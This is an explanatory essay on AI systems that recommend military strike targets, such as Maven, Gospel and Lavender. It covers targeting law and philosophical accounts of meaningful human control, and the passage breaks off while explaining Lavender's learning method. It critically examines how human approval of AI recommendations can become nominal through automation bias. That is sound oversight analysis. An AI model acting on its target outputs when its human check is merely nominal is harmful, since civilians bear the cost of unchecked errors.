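# Tracking and Tracing in AI Systems That Recommend Targets for Military Strikes

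## How strike targets are chosen and where software makes recommendations

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide whom and what to attack, and then attack. Over the past decade, several have added software that sifts intelligence data and recommends people and buildings as targets, while officers still approve the strikes. The best-known examples are the systems Israel has reportedly used in Gaza since 2023 and the American Maven Smart System, a digital map platform made by Palantir. The United States military uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

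In 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, the American military used AI in firing more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets. The figures come from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, which Schogol (2026) confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is about one target every three minutes, but this average does not show how long anyone spent looking at each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners can prepare target files long in advance. On 28 February, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children were killed, and some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault, as ABC 17 News reported.

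Officials respond to such worries by pointing out that a human approves the targets. The dispute is over whether that approval amounts to meaningful human control, which here means enough human control over a system to keep people morally responsible for what it does.

### The steps of a planned strike

Armed forces divide targeting into phases in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting overall goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Most of the software discussed here is used in the second phase. That phase is easier to understand if we divide it into smaller steps and follow one imaginary target through them, such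 as a warehouse that might hold rockets on the edge of a town.

Intelligence collection comes first. Intelligence staff go through material from satellites, drones, intercepted calls, informants and old files. Militaries introduced software at this stage because there was more material than people could read. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that he and his colleagues had often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they lacked analysts and processing capacity. Programs now filter the feeds and pick out what looks unusual, so someone may look at the warehouse because an algorithm flagged trucks arriving at night.

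Someone has to nominate a target, such as a warehouse, by proposing it for attack and giving a reason. Intelligence officers used to do this from files. Decision-support systems, which inform or recommend decisions that a human formally makes, can now produce nominations in bulk. Blanchard and Bruun describe how software nominates people by correlation. It compares data on a person's pattern of life with data on people already under suspicion, and marks the person as a potential target if the two closely match. A mistake in the list of suspects can therefore carry over into the new list. The software may also rank its candidates, in which case staff spend their time on those near the top and have little occasion to look at those it ranked low or left out.

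An intelligence analyst verifies a recommended target before it goes to a commander, checking, for example, whether recent imagery still shows a warehouse and whether a second source confirms that it holds rockets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on target development, which warns in bold type that carelessness in this work can cause the United States strategic damage. Software helps the analyst by fetching images and records, but when the same system both recommends a target and supplies the evidence for it, the check is less independent than it looks.

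Specialists next estimate the harm to civilians. They work out which weapon would destroy the warehouse, at what hour and from what angle, and how many people in the neighbouring houses would probably die. They have long used computer models for part of this calculation. Some commentators hope that AI will improve it by mapping critical infrastructure. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, that helps to choose the munition. An armed force may also set a civilian-casualty limit in advance, which is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which officers may approve a class of strike.

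A military lawyer then advises on whether the plan is lawful. The lawyer works from the file, so if it has the wrong number of residents next door, the advice will be based on the wrong number too. The commander, the officer with legal authority to approve an attack, decides whether to approve it, refuse it, send it back for more work or attach conditions. Software may soon make recommendations at this step too. According to an unnamed defence official in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), which reposts a news story, the military might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, with humans vetting the answer.

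A pilot, a drone crew or an artillery unit carries out the attack. Software tracks the target's location and shows which weapons are available. One Israeli system reportedly alerts its operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place. Afterwards, analysts use imagery and other reports, with some help from software, to judge what the strike destroyed and whom it killed. This last step is easy to neglect when the next targets are waiting, but if nobody learns that a warehouse held furniture, the error that put it on the target list goes uncorrected.

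In practice the steps overlap and sometimes happen in reverse order, and they may take only minutes when a target appears suddenly. The recommendation pipeline is the whole sequence of databases, software, analysts, lawyers and commanders that turns intelligence data into an approved strike.

### Databases, decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about "AI targeting" often conflates tools that do different things. A database retrieves records but does not recommend targets. An officer who enters a warehouse's coordinates gets back what someone previously recorded, such as the building's use and the date an analyst last reviewed it. If the building has changed hands since that review, the record is wrong, and better software for reading it will not correct the error.

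A decision-support system does more than store the data people enter. It may pick out relevant information, forecast what an enemy will do, or recommend an action such as attacking a warehouse. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that such tools are older than the current wave of AI. A traditional program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, and anyone can check the formula. Newer systems adjust to statistical patterns in large datasets, and it is often hard to reconstruct how they got from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", because in many cases the software seems to diminish the human role in the decision.

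The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter fires unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to a strike only if a person believes it and acts. This safeguard is fragile because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to contrary evidence. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends.

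The same machine can also fall into different categories depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system is close to decision support in manual mode, in which the system selects a target and an operator decides whether to fire. It also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which it fires by itself and is therefore an autonomous weapon.

### The legal rules on attacks

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules more fully than any other treaty. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to it, but both accept the core of the following rules as customary law.

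Under the rule of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

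Article 57 sets out the duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I, prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The Protocol gives no number or formula for "excessive", so a commander has to judge each attack individually.

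These duties fall on people, and the rules barely address which tools those people may use. According to ABC 17 News, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told senators in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". That statement covers who approves a strike, but not how much that person relied on the software.

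### Where the demand for human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued its first version of Directive 3000.09, and Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a small British organisation, argued that states should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Diplomats took up the phrase when talks on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva in 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It was vague enough that governments could agree a human ought to control an autonomous weapon without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was.

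Not all states have adopted the wording "meaningful human control". The United States has kept to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this standard has lacked a clear definition. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, forty-two states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the Geneva talks in September 2025, but Australia was not among them.

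Talks on autonomous weapons at first largely left out systems with a human approver, because the definition centred on weapons that attack without human intervention. A system in which an officer must approve every strike appears to include the intervention that campaigners were asking for. The talks also focused on what Nadibaidze and colleagues call the "tail end" of targeting, where the weapon is, and much less on the earlier stages, where software helps to decide what the weapon will hit. Reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew attention to those earlier stages, but in 2025 Blanchard and Bruun still treated it as an open question whether governments should add decision support to the existing talks, start a separate process or do neither.

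American policy has a similar gap. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon comes close to covering decision support, because it includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to an operator or prioritise selected ones, provided the operator keeps control over which to engage. But the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Maven displays information on a screen and does not fire weapons, so it seems to be excluded. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes the equipment that a weapon depends on. The directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out,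 although the agency has played an active part in using armed drones.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile. But the proposed definition applies only to software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so it would still exclude a system that recommends targets and waits for approval.

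A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy. A draft defence bill in Congress, which Liang describes, would write the human-judgment standard into law for military AI as well as for autonomous weapons, and would require systems to keep records of the data and logic used in target selection.

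The human role may be changing. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni and so a weak source, credits Bloomberg with reporting that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. Under that doctrine, commanders would reportedly monitor some AI-initiated actions and be able to veto them, instead of approving each one beforehand. If the account is right, some American systems will move from decision support towards the autonomous weapons that the Geneva talks were originally about.

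Neither those talks nor the American directive has settled what counts as control when software recommends targets and a human approves them. Philosophers have split meaningful human control into two conditions, tracking and tracing. For these systems, tracking requires recommendations to respond to the facts about a target and to the moral reasons that ought to govern an attack, including a commander's reasoning about proportionality. Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who understood the system and recognised their own responsibility for what it did, even when an analyst approves a recommendation in a hurry and the strike kills the wrong people.

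## The tracking and tracing conditions and whether they apply to systems that only recommend

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed the two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* because lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules from the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of it. The two philosophers, both at Delft University of Technology, looked for a theory in the literature on free will, where people have long argued about what kind of control makes someone responsible for an action.

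### Guidance control

Their account starts from "guidance control", an idea the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in a 1998 book. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. Compatibilists can therefore judge responsibility by asking whether the process that led to the action was of the right kind. If responsibility required a special human power to escape ordinary causes, handing any part of a decision to a machine might remove that responsibility.

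That process must respond to reasons, which means that the person must be able to recognise a strong reason to act, or to hold back, and act on it in a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees someone collapse in the street may know that he ought to help and still find it almost impossible to leave the house. We excuse him because he lacks guidance control, since his fear keeps him indoors even when he has an excellent reason to go out.

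The process must also be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising, on decent evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons with great subtlety, but the reasons are the manipulator's. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

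Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted tools as parts of the process too. If an officer chooses targets with the help of software, the officer and the software together form the process that leads to the strike. We can then ask whether that process responds to reasons, which became the tracking condition, and whether anybody owns it, which became the tracing condition.

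### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain how knowledge differs from a belief that happens to be true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with a tennis match. While a viewer is out of the room, rain stops a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer won. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. When the real match resumes, Federer wins it. The viewer had good grounds for a belief that turned out to be true, but did not know who had won, because the belief would have been the same if Federer had lost. An analyst who confirms a target from old imagery is in a similar position, even if the identification is still correct.

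Nozick's solution was to require that the belief vary with the fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a military method, M, for finding out whether children are present at a target:

- If children were not present, M would not report that they were.
- If children were present, M would report that they were.

Both statements cover situations that may never have come up, so a good record so far does not establish either of them.

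For a decision-making system to be under meaningful human control, the full tracking condition requires it to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effects. The system must register the relevant facts, such as the presence of children. It must also put into effect the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if a commander had different reasons for attacking or holding back. A system that responds correctly still fails the condition if nobody can show that it does.

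Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that writers on the subject use "moral reasons" to cover goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. The machine does not need any moral understanding of its own to respond to such reasons. If a lawyer puts a hospital on a no-strike list and the software then leaves that hospital out of its recommendations, the software has responded to the lawyer's reason.

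A system can be highly accurate and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and classified every new picture correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting program could likewise score well by detecting something that the known fighters in its data happened to have in common.

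Tracking does not require perfection either. Probabilistic systems can qualify, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest no figure. Tracking also depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew unaware of it.

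### Tracing

Tracing is an older idea in theories of responsibility. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at that moment, but we still hold the driver responsible because of the choice to drink before driving. Philosophers say that responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had to extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine. They discuss airliners with collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots normally defer in split-second emergencies. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow him to act as he ought to, or to have somebody else check. If he skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision as a result, responsibility traces back to that omission. If he did everything he could and the equipment was faulty, it may trace to an engineer or an inspector. Designers also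 have a duty to build systems that their users can check.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

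The tracing condition can fail when the understanding it requires is split between different people. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the example of a car that can drive itself part of the time. The manufacturer knows the limits of the technology but uses the terms and conditions to shift responsibility for accidents to the drivers. The drivers accept that they are responsible but badly overestimate what the car can do. Tracing fails because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

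Read literally, the phrase "in a position to understand" would let a commander satisfy the condition without ever reading the manual, as long as he could have read it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a system may be out of control if commanders do not feel that its actions are their own, and that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm. A commander who has never read the manual cannot fill that role, so it makes more sense to require actual understanding. Kozlovski observes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person needs to understand only how the system usually behaves or also how it works inside.

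### What counts as the system, and how to test it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the system as including the human operators and the interfaces that support their decisions, as well as the software. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio define a driving system more broadly, to include the vehicles, the people, the roads, and the social, legal and political arrangements around them. One reason for the broader definition is that rules and infrastructure put human intentions into effect. A traffic light does this with a planner's reasons, much as a civilian-casualty limit does with the reasons of whoever set it. Another is that people can sometimes restore control without changing the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under control if the city gives it a separate lane.

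Assessments of military targeting should therefore cover the whole recommendation pipeline. An alert analyst can make up for a poor recommendation, and a daily quota can make good software ineffective by leaving analysts no time to check its output. The broad definition carries a risk, because someone defending a bad program can always say that another part of the pipeline would have caught the mistake. Assessors should find out which part would have caught it, and how.

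Nozick's two conditionals suggest testing a recommendation by changing one morally relevant fact or reason, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the output changes as it should.

In the earlier example of a warehouse that might hold rockets, if the rockets left last week or three families moved in yesterday, the warehouse should come off the list or at least be reassessed. A test for reasons keeps the facts fixed and changes the commander's judgement, so that the commander now thinks the rockets do not justify risking the neighbours' lives. If the recommendation and the strike would go ahead unchanged, the pipeline is not tracking the commander's reason. Another useful test changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of the roof, which should not affect the output.

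The result depends on where one makes the change. If a technician edits the database entry from "warehouse" to "housing" and the recommendation disappears, the software has responded correctly to its data, but this does not show that anyone would have updated the entry when the families arrived. Testing the whole pipeline requires imagining the change in the town itself and following its effects through to the approved strike. A single correct response also proves little, since the program may have dropped the warehouse for an unrelated reason.

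Outsiders can rarely run such trials on a classified system. But they can look for cases in which a fact actually changed, such as a building that was put to a new use, and find out whether the target list changed too.

An invented case shows how a system can meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. An army's software recommends storage buildings as targets in a prosperous district and uses phone signals to work out whether people are inside. Almost everyone there has a phone, so when a family moves into a warehouse, the software takes it off the list. When the commander decides to spare buildings that hold grain, staff enter the instruction and the software removes those too. The system therefore tracks well, but tracing fails. The contractor's engineers know that the software cannot detect people without phones, but they consider the strikes entirely the army's responsibility.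 The commander accepts full responsibility but believes that the software uses heat sensors. Nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for it, so nobody is likely to warn of the danger when the army moves it to a district where few people have phones.

Suppose the army moves it there under a new commander who helped test the software and knows exactly what it misses. She wants to spare families and knows she will have to answer for any deaths, but she has a deadline and no better tool. A family without a phone moves into another warehouse, which stays on the list, and the strike kills them. The tracing condition is met because the deaths can be traced to a commander who understood the software's limits and her own responsibility, but the tracking condition is not met because the pipeline responded neither to the family's presence nor to her wish to spare them.

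The case would be different if she had not cared about the family. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. They conclude that both conditions are satisfied, because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee lawful or decent conduct. The example also raises the disputed question of whose reasons a targeting system should track, since a pipeline can track a commander's reasons without tracking the requirements of the law.

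### The argument that human approval is enough

Some people would say that decision-support systems need no such test, because a human makes the decision. Kozlovski (2024), in *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, presents a version of this argument before rejecting it. With its steps spelled out, it goes roughly as follows:

1. People demanded meaningful human control because of weapons that attack without a human decision.
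2. A decision-support system cannot attack anything. Its output has no effect until an authorised person approves it.
3. A person with the authority to approve or refuse a strike controls whether it happens.
4. Whoever controls whether a strike happens is responsible for it.
5. Human approval therefore provides both control and responsibility, and there is no need to ask whether the software tracks reasons or who understands it.

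Kozlovski supports the argument with three roles that the Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini say a human must keep. The first is to act as a fail-safe, which an analyst can do by rejecting any recommendation that would break the law. The second is to be someone who can be held accountable, and an approval shows who let the recommendation through. The third is to exercise moral agency, and a recommendation passes through many people, each with a conscience.

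The usual way of classifying weapons makes the argument look stronger. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, ranks weapons by how much they can do without a person. It puts "in-the-loop" systems, such as a single-action pistol, at the bottom because they do not work unless a human acts. A recommendation that needs approval seems similar to a pistol that needs someone to pull the trigger. Some definitions of control also seem to support the argument. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) broadly defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. An officer with a veto would seem to meet that definition easily.

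The demand for meaningful human control began with autonomous weapons, partly because people feared that nobody would be responsible for the deaths. The same fear can arise when a human approves each strike. Researchers have since widened the field accordingly, and *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) lists recommender and decision-support systems among the four main areas to which the idea applies. A program that only recommends cannot itself attack. The argument for exempting such programs therefore depends mostly on the claim that authority to approve a strike amounts to control over it.

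Two officers could have the same authority but use it differently. One compares each recommendation with recent imagery and a second source, and sends doubtful cases back, while the other approves every recommendation. If families had moved into the warehouse, the first officer would probably have refused the strike and the second would have approved it. Something other than authority must explain why only the first officer responds to the facts.

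A defender of the argument could answer that the second officer had control and neglected to use it. That answer works, and he is to blame, if he had the time, the evidence and the freedom to refuse, but it fails if he had thirty seconds and a screen showing only a name and a score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list several ways a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. The person may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally. For example, an approving officer can strike out one name but may have no say over the list of suspects from which the software learned. He may also lack information or options, or misjudge what the system can do.

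Campaigners for human control raised this problem as early as 2016, when Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Abbink and colleagues quote, wrote that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in a substantive sense. More recently, the State of Palestine told the United Nations that meaningful human control must be distinguished from "nominal human input", a contrast that GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group, takes up in its study of the Israeli systems. The comparison with a pistol also fails, because someone firing a pistol can usually see what it is pointing at, while an officer approving a recommendation sees what the pipeline displays.

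Even if the officer does control whether the strike happens, that does not automatically make the officer responsible for it. Kozlovski's 2025 paper discusses an imaginary case from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel manager with the final say over hiring, rejects an applicant because an accredited program advises it. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it is sound and cannot see how it reached its advice. He knows that he is rejecting her, but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that, although the decision was formally his, he lacks the knowledge required for direct moral responsibility.

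Officers who use targeting software may be less innocent than Herbert. Many will know that it makes mistakes, which puts them closer to the person who tosses a coin and cannot blame the coin. This is probably the best reply for defenders of the argument, and it works for an officer who had a real choice about relying on the software. But someone who tosses a coin knows exactly how a coin behaves. An officer who knows only vaguely that the software sometimes errs may be to blame for trusting it, but tracing requires someone who understood what it would do.

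According to Kozlovski, tracing requires a person with suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility, so picking someone to carry the blame does not satisfy it. An army therefore could not satisfy tracing just by writing into its regulations that the approver is always responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant control is unfair, and that courts may find such responsibility hard to enforce.

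The argument is partly right. Software that recommends does not have to meet both conditions by itself, just as armies can use informants who sometimes lie, provided that somebody checks what they say. A careful human decision is one way for a pipeline to meet the conditions, but whether it does so depends on what the humans can see and do, and on the rest of the pipeline. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that legal writing on verification has so far concentrated on the operators, especially their time, knowledge and biases. These matter, but an unhurried and unbiased analyst who checks a recommendation against an inaccurate database can still approve the wrong building.

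### Will-extending and will-offloading systems

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a fully autonomous weapon can be under meaningful human control while a system that only recommends targets may not be. This reverses the usual ranking of the two. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published the paper online in November 2025.

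A "will-extending" system carries out a purpose that a competent user has already formed. Wood imagines a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in an area and has an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably tell tanks from bulldozers. The soldier can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the soldier knowingly took that risk, much like someone who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from. Nobody supervises the weapon in flight, but a person has decided what it should attack, where and when.

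A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand their judgment over to it. Wood's main example is AI decision support, even when humans make every decision to strike. The recommendation arrives before the human has formed a view, so it shapes all the thinking that follows. Automation bias and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, add to the effect. The user also knows that the software has processed more information than any person could, and may come to trust it more than their own judgment. Wood bases this account on existing research into human bias and reports no experiment with targeting staff. He accepts that not every decision-support system has this effect, and that design and training can make a large difference.

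Wood considers the objection that the two kinds of system are not so different, since a senior officer might set the parameters for a decision-support system, just as a soldier sets the limits for an autonomous weapon, and then tell analysts to act on the results. He answers that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas with decision support people come in only after the machine has produced its recommendation. This describes the analysts, but it does not quite meet the objection about the senior officer. He may have thought hard about the parameters and may get exactly the strikes he wanted, in which case the software could extend his will even though the analysts below him offload theirs.

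Wood also rejects the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it. He imagines an office thermostat whose owner has forgotten that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat cannot track this moral reason for turning up the heat, yet it is plainly under the owner's control, and the fault lies with the owner's memory. Wood argues that the law likewise requires people to use a weapon properly but does not require the weapon to track reasons.

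The objection is strong if the machine has to do the tracking alone. It is weaker if the system includes the owner, who would have turned up the heat if he had remembered. Wood's precautions with the anti-tank weapon also resemble the separate lane for self-driving cars, because in both cases people arrange the surroundings so that a limited machine does not meet situations it cannot handle. A disagreement remains about cases where the person forgets. Wood would call that negligent use of a system under control, while under the tracking condition the owner and thermostat together have failed to respond to a relevant reason.

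The two accounts agree about formal authority. Wood writes that control requires competence, and that it is not enough for a human to deploy the system. Finding out whether a particular targeting system extends its users' judgment or replaces it would require knowing what the analysts saw before they decided, how long they had, and how often they rejected a recommendation.

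## What is reported about the Israeli systems used in Gaza

Almost none of that information is public for the systems Israel has used in Gaza, and outside researchers have had no access to them. The evidence consists of anonymous officers' accounts to journalists, the Israeli military's replies, and a few talks and interviews from before the war, in which senior officers openly promoted the technology.

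+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published the two investigations that most later accounts draw on. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023, nearly two months after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and Israel began bombing Gaza. It described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings as targets. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared the following April and described two more systems. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a listed person arrives at a given place.

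### The Gospel

The Israeli air force used to run out of targets a few weeks into a war. According to RUSI, a British defence think tank, the government announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to prevent this, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts who would fill a "bank" of targets before the fighting began.

The Gospel helps to fill that bank. The most detailed description is in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. The input is a shared store of intelligence that soldiers call "the pool", which includes intercepted messages, satellite footage and social-media data. Hundreds of smaller prediction programs search this material, and analysts use the Gospel to query their combined results. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters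 used to hide their digging when they buried rockets. A former officer told Dwoskin that the tools did a week's work in half an hour. The output is a location, such as the coordinates of a tunnel or a launcher. An analyst vets it, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the bank.

An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language tools that process the pool missed important slang. Hamas members often said "batikh" (watermelon) when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit.

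The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) gives a similar outline in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement it last updated in October 2026. The IDF says the Gospel merges separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to look at more closely. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before it goes any further.

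It is less clear what kinds of buildings the Gospel recommends. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing press reports, lists four kinds of target: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings that the army reportedly bombs to put pressure on Hamas through the population. In the original report, +972 Magazine used these categories to sort everything the air force had struck. It linked the Gospel specifically only to the homes, though it noted that the system also produced other recommendations. The report therefore does not establish that software recommended the power targets, which made up half of the 2,687 targets Israel bombed in the first five days.

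The best-known figure about the Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, in an interview with the Israeli site Ynet that The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. Kochavi said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the new "machine" produced 100 in one day. He was speaking of targets in general and praising a directorate with hundreds of staff as well as its software, so the figure does not isolate what the Gospel did for the targeting of buildings, although people often quote it as if it did. He also chose a slow period for his comparison and did not say how many of the 100 targets were sound.

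Colonel Yoav, who ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, gave a much lower figure for the same war. He told a Tel Aviv University conference in February 2023 that digital methods had helped to produce 200 new targets in ten days, or 20 a day, The Jerusalem Post reported. The two men were probably counting the output of different tools, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the Gospel alone.

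Dwoskin reports that the army began the present war with a bank of targets that analysts had compiled over years, which the bombing depleted. Officers then turned to the Gospel, which quickly supplied hundreds of additional targets, and two people familiar with the operation said that this allowed the campaign to continue without interruption. The pace of the strikes makes their account plausible. According to +972 Magazine, the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day in 2014 and 2021, and ran out of valuable ones after between ten days and three weeks. In the first 35 days of this war it struck 15,000, or more than 400 a day. The army had also widened its definition of a target, which helped it keep going, and no published figure separates this effect from that of the software.

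### Lavender

The army needed Lavender because it had widened its definition of a target. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars it marked only senior militants to be killed in their homes, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said nobody knew who the junior members were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

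Lavender reportedly uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a fighter in Hamas or the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers then locate people with high ratings, usually by finding their homes, and prepare a strike.

The software learns to rate people from a list of those whom analysts already believe to be militants. It compares the people on the list with everyone else on features such as whom they phone, which chat groups they belong to and how often they change address. Features common among the people on the list and rare in the rest of the population raise a person's rating. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender and gave examples of such features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and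 changing phones every few months. Dwoskin's sources listed similar features for Lavender itself, as well as being named in Hamas files.

Human Rights Watch believes the method is "positive unlabelled learning", which engineers use when they have confirmed examples of what they are looking for but no confirmed examples of anything else. In Gaza, the analysts had a list of suspected militants but no list of people they had cleared. Everyone off the list was unlabelled, including a great many civilians and some undiscovered militants.

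A standard version of the method deals with this by assuming that the known militants are a typical sample of all militants. If c is the fraction of militants whom analysts have already identified, then for a person with a given set of features:

chance of being on the analysts' list = c × chance of being a militant

The software can estimate the left-hand side from the data and divide by c. If analysts know one militant in five, c is 0.2, and someone whose features give a 10 per cent chance of being on the list has a 50 per cent chance of being a militant. The calculation goes wrong if the known militants are not typical of all militants. Nobody outside the military knows whether Lavender uses this version, but any method that learns from known militants has a similar weakness, and B.'s remark suggests that it mattered. The army's examples probably over-represented senior or closely watched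 members, while the people it wanted to find were junior.

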